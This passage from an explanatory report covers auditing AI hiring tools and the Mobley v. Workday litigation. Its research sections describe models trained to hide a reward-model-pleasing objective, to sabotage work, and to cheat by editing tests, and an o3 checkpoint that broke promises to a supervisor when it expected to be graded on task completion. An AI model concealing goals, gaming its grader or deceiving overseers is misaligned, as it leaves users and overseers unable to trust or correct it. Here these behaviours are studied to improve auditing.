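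The researchers left a few of the biases out of this later training, and the model exploited those too. A model that had only picked up habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would have ignored the biases it had never practiced. This one had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and used the documents to work out how. By comparison, a résumé model that has learned to reward squash players won't start rewarding sailors if it reads that recruiters like sailing.

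Marks and colleagues planted this objective, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that doing so took months. The study therefore tests whether auditors can find such an objective, but doesn't show how often models develop one by themselves.

### Four teams look for it

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had a sample of its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. The first three found the objective, while the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

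One technique exploited a gap in the training. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when an auditor made it write the user's next message. It revealed the objective in 1.2% of those samples, and in 11.4% when it instead had to complete a third-person description of the assistant. At those rates, an auditor would have a 91% chance of seeing the objective at least once in 20 third-person samples, but only a 70% chance in 100 samples of the user's message.

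Researchers also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features became active when the model was acting on its hidden objective, even in harmless conversations.

AI agents later replayed the game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to get stuck on their first ideas. The most useful tools examined the model's internal activity and searched its training data by meaning.

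The experiment had only four teams, and another team without access might have succeeded. Searching the training data also worked unusually well here because it included documents that spelled out the biases. A hiring model's data would probably contain no such documents, but it would contain the training label, which is often enough to identify a declared proxy.

### Is inside access always necessary?

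Later results are more mixed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and released the trained model for others to study. Like the original, it exploited biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, but it was less likely to reveal its objective. After the last stage of training it almost never did so, even when the automated questioner already had the answer. Prompting it to write as the user or in the third person no longer revealed the objective either.

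The altered model's internal activity was more revealing. The researchers examined it with a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature became active wherever the altered model exploited a bias, for instance by adding pointless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active when the model processed the invented documents. But in the ordinary model this feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have missed its significance. The researchers didn't run another auditing game to test whether auditors would miss it.

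*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had learned not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many passages for the examined model to continue. None of the five tools that read or altered the examined model's internal activity did as well. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

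Access to a model's internals is therefore sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough. But these results provide little evidence about access to training data, because none of the tools searched it. The text-completion tool also did best on models that had learned their behavior from documents, perhaps because those models repeated text from the documents. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often saw the internal evidence but failed to interpret it. A better model might have made better use of that evidence.

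Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly.

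The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost among thousands of other conversations. Averages can hide arbitrary hiring decisions in the same way, so auditors should also read the most suspicious individual cases. The saboteurs had not learned to hide their behavior from auditors, so the exercise doesn't show that the audit would catch one that had.

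### A hiring bias that the written reasoning leaves out

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models for bias that nobody had planted. The researchers gave the models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models recommended interviews for Black and White applicants at nearly the same rate, as earlier studies had found.

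The researchers then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

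The effect was hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10%. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted all the phrases in Meta's description that might have encouraged the models to favor minorities, such as its mention of people from all backgrounds.

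Newer models may be less sensitive. Gao and colleagues found racial gaps of at most about 3 points when their prompts named the employer, but those prompts didn't describe the employer's culture. Even so, a vendor's test with a generic prompt doesn't show how the model will behave once an employer adds its own text.

Employers may not be able to detect such a bias by reading the model's explanation of each decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its reasoning never indicated that race or sex had affected the decision. It would describe one applicant's experience as sufficient and the other's as insufficient, though both résumés listed the same experience.

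The bias is best described as an undeclared feature, because the omission doesn't prove that the models were concealing anything. A model may produce a plausible explanation without representing the real cause of its decision, just as a recruiter may sincerely believe that an applicant's hobby had no influence.

Auditors can search for such features using only a model's outputs. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the process:

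1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. Another model edits many applications to add or remove each feature.
3. The system keeps a feature if it significantly changes decisions but the written reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In hiring tests on seven models, the method found known effects of names and gender as well as previously unknown ones. For example, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when résumés showed better Spanish. That may be reasonable for some jobs, so someone still has to judge whether each feature is relevant. Some models cited race or gender in their written reasoning often enough that the method excluded those features.

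### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. At each stage of processing, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for invented examples associated with Black and White people and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model distinguishes the groups. For each new résumé, they took the model's list of numbers, v, and moved it along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, b:

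v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the résumé's position along the direction, and u has length 1. Suppose the examples associated with Black people average 4 on this scale and those associated with White people average 2, so the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.2 moves up by 0.8, so both end up at 3. The model can then no longer use this direction to distinguish the groups, though other directions may still contain some information about race. The researchers made the same edit for gender and applied both edits throughout the model.

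The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in an alumni group of a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, even though the researchers hadn't used colleges to find the direction. Deleting names from a résumé leaves such clues in place.

The cost to general ability varied. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores changed as follows:

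| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 points. But neither result shows whether an edited model still selects the better-qualified applicants, because it could accept the same number of people and choose worse ones. Before using the edit, a vendor should test the model on pairs of résumés with different qualifications, as Castleman and colleagues did. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, so a vendor can't use it on a closed model available only through the developer's interface.

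### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Ordinary training can also push a model toward an unintended objective. Developers train models on tasks that an automated grader scores. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model whose objective is a high score behaves the same as one whose objective is to help the user. Their behavior differs when the grader's scoring conflicts with what users want, or when the model treats its output as ungraded.

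In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested.

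Their main experiments used trivial choices in computer code, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, which work equally well. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents according to which the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is a simple difference:

grader gap = share of programs with double marks from the first copy − share from the second copy

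If the first copy uses double marks in 90% of programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points and the model follows the grader's preference. A gap of −80 would mean that it follows the users' preference. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference attributed it to the others too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average, perhaps because its training had been too weak. The method also detected a change in two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests during training by Redwood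 Research, a safety group. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The most worrying result, about honesty, comes from a test of versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
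|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that honesty would score well. This evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the released o3 also had safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds that finding no gap in a new model wouldn't rule out reward-seeking, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs.

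Other evidence suggests that models can track their graders without mentioning them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, reports signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never wrote about being graded.

### How this differs from criterion contamination

Part of this problem is what personnel psychologists call criterion contamination. A language model trained with a grader that rewards confident-sounding answers learns to sound confident, just as a selection tool trained on ratings influenced by likability learns to favor likable applicants.

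But reward-seeking, unlike criterion contamination, is a property of the model rather than a fault in the measure, so it can exist even when the grader is perfect. A model that helps users only because the grader rewards helpfulness may stop helping when its input suggests that nobody is grading, even if the grader's measure of helpfulness is uncontaminated.

An ordinary scoring formula and a reward-seeking language model also respond differently to new information. If supervisors stop caring about likability, the formula will keep rewarding it until someone retrains the formula on new ratings. The language model could change its behavior as soon as it learned of the new preference, much as an applicant might answer a personality questionnaire with whatever she thinks the employer wants to hear. The experiment with two copies detects this kind of change.

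This weakens the usual remedy for contaminated ratings, which is to add a second measure that supervisors don't control, because a reward-seeking model may optimize for that measure too. If such a model screened résumés, it could treat applicants equally during a bias audit because it had inferred that equal treatment would score well. Højmark and colleagues didn't test hiring, so this is only a possibility, but it is another reason for auditors to disguise their tests, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

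### What each party in hiring can check

Several of these methods need access that an employer rarely has:

| What the auditor has | Who usually has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of real applicants | Employer and vendor | Impact ratios and, with performance records, validity coefficients |
| Freedom to submit invented applications | Vendor; anyone, if the model is publicly available | Paired tests and automated searches for undeclared features |
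| Control over the raw text that the model continues | Developer; anyone, for an open-weight model | Making the model write as the user or complete a document |
| Weights | Developer; anyone, for an open-weight model | Reading and editing internal activity, and retraining copies with different beliefs |
| Training data and labels | Vendor or developer, whichever trained the model | Identifying declared proxies and tracing where a behavior came from |

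A vendor that builds its product on another company's closed model may have neither the weights nor the original training data, so it may be unable to answer some of an employer's questions even if it wants to. Employers also shouldn't rely on general assurances. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite research by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors' claims about reducing bias often lacked evidence.

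An employer can still ask for things any vendor should be able to provide. The most useful are the exact prompt, the training label for any model the vendor trained itself, and permission to submit test applications through the live system. The prompt matters because Karvonen and Marks produced large gaps by changing only the prompt. If the prompt contains the employer's own company description, the test applications should be run with that description included.

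None of these studies tested a deployed hiring tool for a concealed goal. The auditing exercises used models with planted behaviors, the hiring studies used general models in simulated decisions, and Højmark and colleagues studied coding. The documented faults in the tools from Amazon, pymetrics and Humantic AI involved proxies and undeclared features, so an employer with a limited budget should look for those before looking for concealed goals.

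Access to a model's internals can't settle whether the tool selects good workers. A sparse autoencoder might reveal that a model gives weight to confident writing, but only the employer's performance records can show whether confident writers do the job better.

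## Mobley v. Workday and the laws that ask whether a tool is job-related

Few employers or vendors publish evidence that a hiring tool predicts performance. US discrimination law can force them to produce it, but only after someone shows that the tool has adverse impact. The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicants have pursued since February 2023 against Workday, a large seller of human resources software. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether they predict job performance.

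### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The law on *disparate impact*, the legal term for adverse impact, begins with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required a high school diploma for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. From the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it also required new employees to pass two general tests for those jobs. Statewide, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, which gives an impact ratio of 0.35. The company had not studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to the work, and employees without diplomas were doing those jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled that good intentions were no defense and that a test had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

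In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had hired a psychologist four months before the trial to correlate employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because the tests predicted the rankings in some jobs but not others, and because nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by a better worker. The psychologist had also studied experienced White employees in senior jobs, while the mill used the tests on inexperienced applicants, many of them Black, for junior jobs. A vendor that validates a model on a client's current staff, using one vague rating per person, repeats two of these mistakes.

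Congress wrote the resulting sequence into Title VII in 1991:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less adverse impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

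Suppose a bank's model has a validity coefficient of 0.30 and an impact ratio of 0.70. A sound validation study could get the bank through the second step. But if the vendor also has a version with a coefficient of 0.29 and a ratio of 0.85, the bank could lose at the third. AI tools may be more vulnerable to this challenge than paper tests, because developers can easily produce many versions of a model. pymetrics routinely did this to find an accurate model that passed the four-fifths rule.

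If the plaintiff fails at the first step, the employer never has to show that the tool predicts anything. But an employer can't avoid the second step by showing that its final results were balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written test even though the state ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of White candidates. Applicants could challenge an automated first screen in the same way.

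### What counts as proof

The 1978 *Uniform Guidelines* explain what federal agencies expect at the second step. An employer that relies on a correlation with performance should choose a criterion that represents important parts of the job, consider whether supervisors' ratings are biased, and keep test scores from the raters. The correlation should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level. An employer can rely on a study done elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough.

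The guidelines also rule out much vendor marketing as evidence, including promotional literature, testimonials, and figures on how many companies use a test. A test's name doesn't count either, so a vendor can't establish that a score measures dependability by calling it "dependability".

These standards cover race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not age or disability. This matters for Workday because the largest group of plaintiffs is suing over age. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice with adverse impact by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving job-relatedness. Matching applicants' skills to a job advertisement might well qualify, even if nobody has checked whether the match predicts performance. The biggest claim could therefore end without any validity evidence. The Americans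 with Disabilities Act is stricter, because it requires the employer to show that a selection criterion is job-related if it tends to screen out people with disabilities.

### Derek Mobley's claims

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes the allegations of Derek Mobley, the original plaintiff. At that stage she had to assume they were true. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and has a finance degree from Morehouse College. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. One job closely matched work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

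Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools learned from biased data, and that some algorithms were trained only on a company's current employees and so favored people like them. If this is true, the tools used the same kind of proxy as pymetrics did. Mobley also alleges that Workday's tools integrate "pymetrics", apparently meaning the game-based assessments. Workday disputes that it trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, and told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

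A hundred rejections are only weak evidence of discrimination by themselves. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had a 7.6% chance of an offer, the probability of 100 failures would be about 0.04%. But if he applied for more competitive jobs, where the chance was 2%, the probability would be 13%. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but a simple rule set by the employer could also have produced it.

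Lin found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegations about biased training data, made the claim plausible, which is all a plaintiff needs at the start of a case.

### When a software vendor is an employer's agent

Workday argued that laws about employers don't apply to a software vendor. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if its customers hand over a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function instead of a person.

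She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over 40, the software company isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools went beyond applying the employer's criteria and recommended some candidates while rejecting others.

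At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the design. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, apparently nobody could be held responsible for intentional discrimination in that situation. Her reasoning is persuasive for other hidden objectives too, since employers often know little about what a vendor's model selects for.

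Lin dismissed two other theories. She ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also ruled that he hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing about a tool's effects is not the same as intending them. He could revive that claim if discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, revealed such an intention. The case could proceed on disparate impact, which doesn't require intent to discriminate.

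### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a *collective action*, in which people with similar claims can choose to join. Four other plaintiffs over 40 had said that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through the platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this to mean that:

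- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools is Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application and compares them. It labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or the tool can't produce a score. A "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, but Lin left the parties to work out the cutoff.

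Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off, that applicants' qualifications differ, and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin replied that whether the AI disadvantages older applicants is a question common to all of them. To seek an order stopping a discriminatory practice, applicants need to show only that it denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply for jobs through Workday's platform. They don't have to show that they would have got the job, though they might have to if they seek damages.

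This decision was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the bar for it low. The decision's only direct effect was that applicants would be notified and could join the collective. Lin said Workday could ask her to dissolve it once both sides had gathered more evidence.

The age claim also depends on whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, and not only employees, sue over disparate impact. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that it doesn't. Lin ruled that it does in 2024 and again on March 6, 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the 2026 ruling unsurprising because decades of cases and regulations support the applicants' side. Workday wanted the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, to review the question immediately. According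 to Law360's case-tracking page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July because an early appeal wouldn't advance the litigation. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with Workday, the federal age claim could fail regardless of the data.

### The June 2026 ruling

On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let applicants from other states sue under California's discrimination law because they alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday can also be directly liable under that law for what it does on employers' behalf, whether or not those employers are liable. The ruling could extend California's rules to a lot of hiring outside California.

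Lin also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. She had dismissed it in March because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect such conditions. The new version alleges that the tools can use signs such as medical leave or a pattern consistent with treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as another example. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's models use these signs, but the claim is consistent with Fuller and colleagues' finding that much simpler software often rejects people with an employment gap of more than six months.

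Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and the theory that Workday is liable because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Both went beyond the amendments she had allowed, so she did not rule on their merits.

### Workday's defense

Workday says the claims are false. A spokesperson told HR Dive that Workday's tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. The company also says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups.

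The argument about customers' control is serious, because a score that recruiters ignore can't cause a rejection. The argument about protected traits is weaker, because Amazon's models didn't need a field for applicants' sex to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Comparing skills with a job advertisement at least starts from the content of the job, but it predicts performance only if the employer asked for the right skills.

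The plaintiffs asked on September 14, 2026 to turn the case into a class action, which would cover people automatically unless they opted out. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives the fullest account of the filings. Workday's main arguments are:

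- There is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of people in the collective.
- The three challenged features came from two different companies, were trained on different data, and are configured by each customer.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to say what caused the rejections.
- Plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

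The missing age data are the plaintiffs' most serious problem, since they have to prove a disparate impact on older applicants. They may be able to estimate ages from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025. The comparison of employers is weak evidence because it leaves out the applicants who succeeded. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the AI made older applicants' chances much worse.

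Workday's emphasis on differences between jobs could also make its features harder to defend later. If they work so differently from job to job that nobody can judge their impact as a whole, a single study is unlikely to show that they are job-related for every job.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members could still sue individually, though few would find that worth the cost.

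### What discovery could reveal

A published bias audit usually gives selection or scoring rates for broad groups. In a lawsuit, plaintiffs can ask for individual scores, the employer's decision in each case, the settings each employer chose, the training data, and any validation studies. With these, an expert could calculate impact ratios for separate jobs and test how closely recruiters followed the scores. Workday has confirmed that it can see which customers turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score.

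The plaintiffs have had trouble getting much of this evidence. According to a 2025 order reproduced by Counsel Stack, they asked for data on the group membership of the people in Workday's bias evaluations, and the company said no such data existed. A second ruling, on May 29, 2026, went mostly against the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but the court held that merely saying they exist doesn't waive the privilege. PYMNTS, summarizing an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, says that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, which appears to conflict with the other accounts.

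The court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because customers own the data under Workday's contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some customers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports to the government on the makeup of its own workforce, which may show what the company knew about disparities when it used the tools itself.

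Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible legal advice, but it lets a company tell the public it tests for bias while keeping an unfavorable result secret. The privilege is still useful, because some companies might not test at all if plaintiffs could use the results. Courts could reduce the problem by giving plaintiffs' experts enough raw data to run their own tests.

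Even complete access to the scores wouldn't show whether they predict job performance, because that also requires performance records, which employers hold. The question becomes central only if the plaintiffs first prove a disparate impact.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley in court in 2024, but the federal government has since turned against disparate impact liability, the doctrine his case depends on. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and set a policy of eliminating such liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). Bloomberg Government reported that the EEOC had also removed its AI guidance from its website.

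In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the reading of Title VII behind the *Uniform Guidelines* unconstitutional. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the opinion.

An executive order can't change a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind courts, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. The *Uniform Guidelines* also remain in effect in December 2026. The EEOC's timetable would end its part of them in January 2027, but the other agencies that adopted them have their own copies. If every agency dropped the guidelines, the three-step test would still apply, but employers would lose the main official description of what a validation study should contain. Judges would probably rely more on earlier cases and the profession's standards.

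Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general said in joint guidance issued on September 17, 2026, that disparate impact liability is valid and enforceable under state and federal law.

Opponents of the doctrine argue that it pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. They can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough, and the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against the firefighters who had. Defenders reply that Congress deliberately put the doctrine in the statute, and that an employer may keep a test with a low impact ratio if the test is job-related and no alternative is equally good.

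For AI tools, the defenders have the better argument, because a model can penalize a group through an undeclared feature that nobody intended or noticed, and a law against intentional discrimination wouldn't cover that. But the critics are right that the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to equalize selection rates, which an employer can do with a tool that doesn't predict job performance. Requiring validity evidence for every scored hiring tool, whatever its impact ratios, would close this loophole, though small employers would need to rely on studies of similar jobs elsewhere.

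### Do newer laws require proof that a tool works?

None of the main state laws requires an employer to show in advance that a hiring tool predicts job performance. The EU comes closest, but its rules for hiring tools don't apply yet.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone show that the tool predicts performance? |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 1, 2025 | Only as a defense, if the tool has adverse impact |
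| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No advance requirement |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start on January 1, 2027 | No |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Partly in force since October 1, 2026 | No advance requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools | Not directly, but the provider must report accuracy |

California's regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated tools and follow much the same sequence as Title VII. Employers must keep related records for four years, which should make later lawsuits easier to investigate. The regulations also make anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant evidence, though such testing does not measure a tool's validity.

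Separate California privacy regulations come closer to requiring that a hiring tool work. From January 1, 2027, covered businesses must generally let people opt out of significant automated decisions. An employer can refuse applicants an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, the tool works for that purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer using this exception may have to explain how it knows the tool works, but the regulations don't require a validation study.

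Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. These rules could expose some undeclared features, but they don't help an applicant whom a tool rejects for a reason unrelated to either the job or a protected trait.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it before that date. The old law's central duty was reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) mistakenly attributes to the new law. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions, and opportunities to correct data and ask for human review. An applicant might learn that a score counted against her without learning whether it had any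 connection with job performance.

Under Connecticut's law, using an automated tool is no defense against a discrimination claim. According to Mills, the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account but doesn't have to. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose a tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses.

The EU AI Act classifies tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have to use relevant and representative data, arrange for human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy for the tool's intended purpose, and state that accuracy in the instructions they give employers. But a provider may be able to choose a convenient purpose. If a model's stated purpose is to predict which applicants recruiters will shortlist, its predictions could be 90% accurate and still be unrelated to job performance.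 For most hiring tools, the provider will also assess its own compliance.

The Act's most useful requirement for finding a hidden objective is that the provider's technical documentation must record what the system is designed to optimize for, along with its main design choices and assumptions. That should reveal a declared proxy to anyone who reads the file, but rejected applicants, unlike regulators, can't demand to see it. Employers could ask for the same information before they sign a contract, without waiting until December 2027.

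## A worked audit for a proxy objective

An employer that hires enough people can find out what a scoring tool selects for without waiting for a lawsuit or a new law. The example here is invented so that the right answer is certain. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 applications a year for jobs as claims handlers and hires 200 people. It is choosing between two models, A and B. Model A picks people who would do the job better, but the insurer's managers would be happier with the people B picks.

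### Two models and a misleading rating

Applicants differ in skill, S, which is how well they can judge a claim, and in polish, P, which is how well they write and present themselves. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are unrelated to each other and to sex or race. Only skill affects how well people do this job:

true performance: Y = 0.5S + noise

Managers are equally impressed by polish:

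managers' rating: R = 0.5S + 0.5P + noise

The noise in each formula stands for everything else, such as health or luck. The two noise terms are unrelated, and each brings the variance of its formula's result to 1.

Model A's score depends only on skill (S), while Model B's score is 0.6S + 0.8P, where P is polish. A vendor could easily end up with Model B by using managers' ratings as the training label. Model B's score has a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings, compared with 0.71 for the best possible predictor, which would weight skill and polish equally.

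Because skill and polish are independent, each correlation is the product of the two skill weights plus the product of the two polish weights. For B and the ratings, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.70. For B and true performance, it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with managers' ratings | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with true performance | 0.50 | 0.30 |
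| Expected impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average rating of the top 20% by score | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Average true performance of the top 20% by score | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations above the average applicant. Each is the correlation multiplied by 1.4, the average score of the top fifth. About 156 of 200 people hired with A would perform better than the median applicant, compared with about 134 of 200 hired with B.

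Models A and B would both pass a bias audit. But if the insurer replaced A with B, its managers would report that new staff had improved, while the work got worse.

### What the job requires

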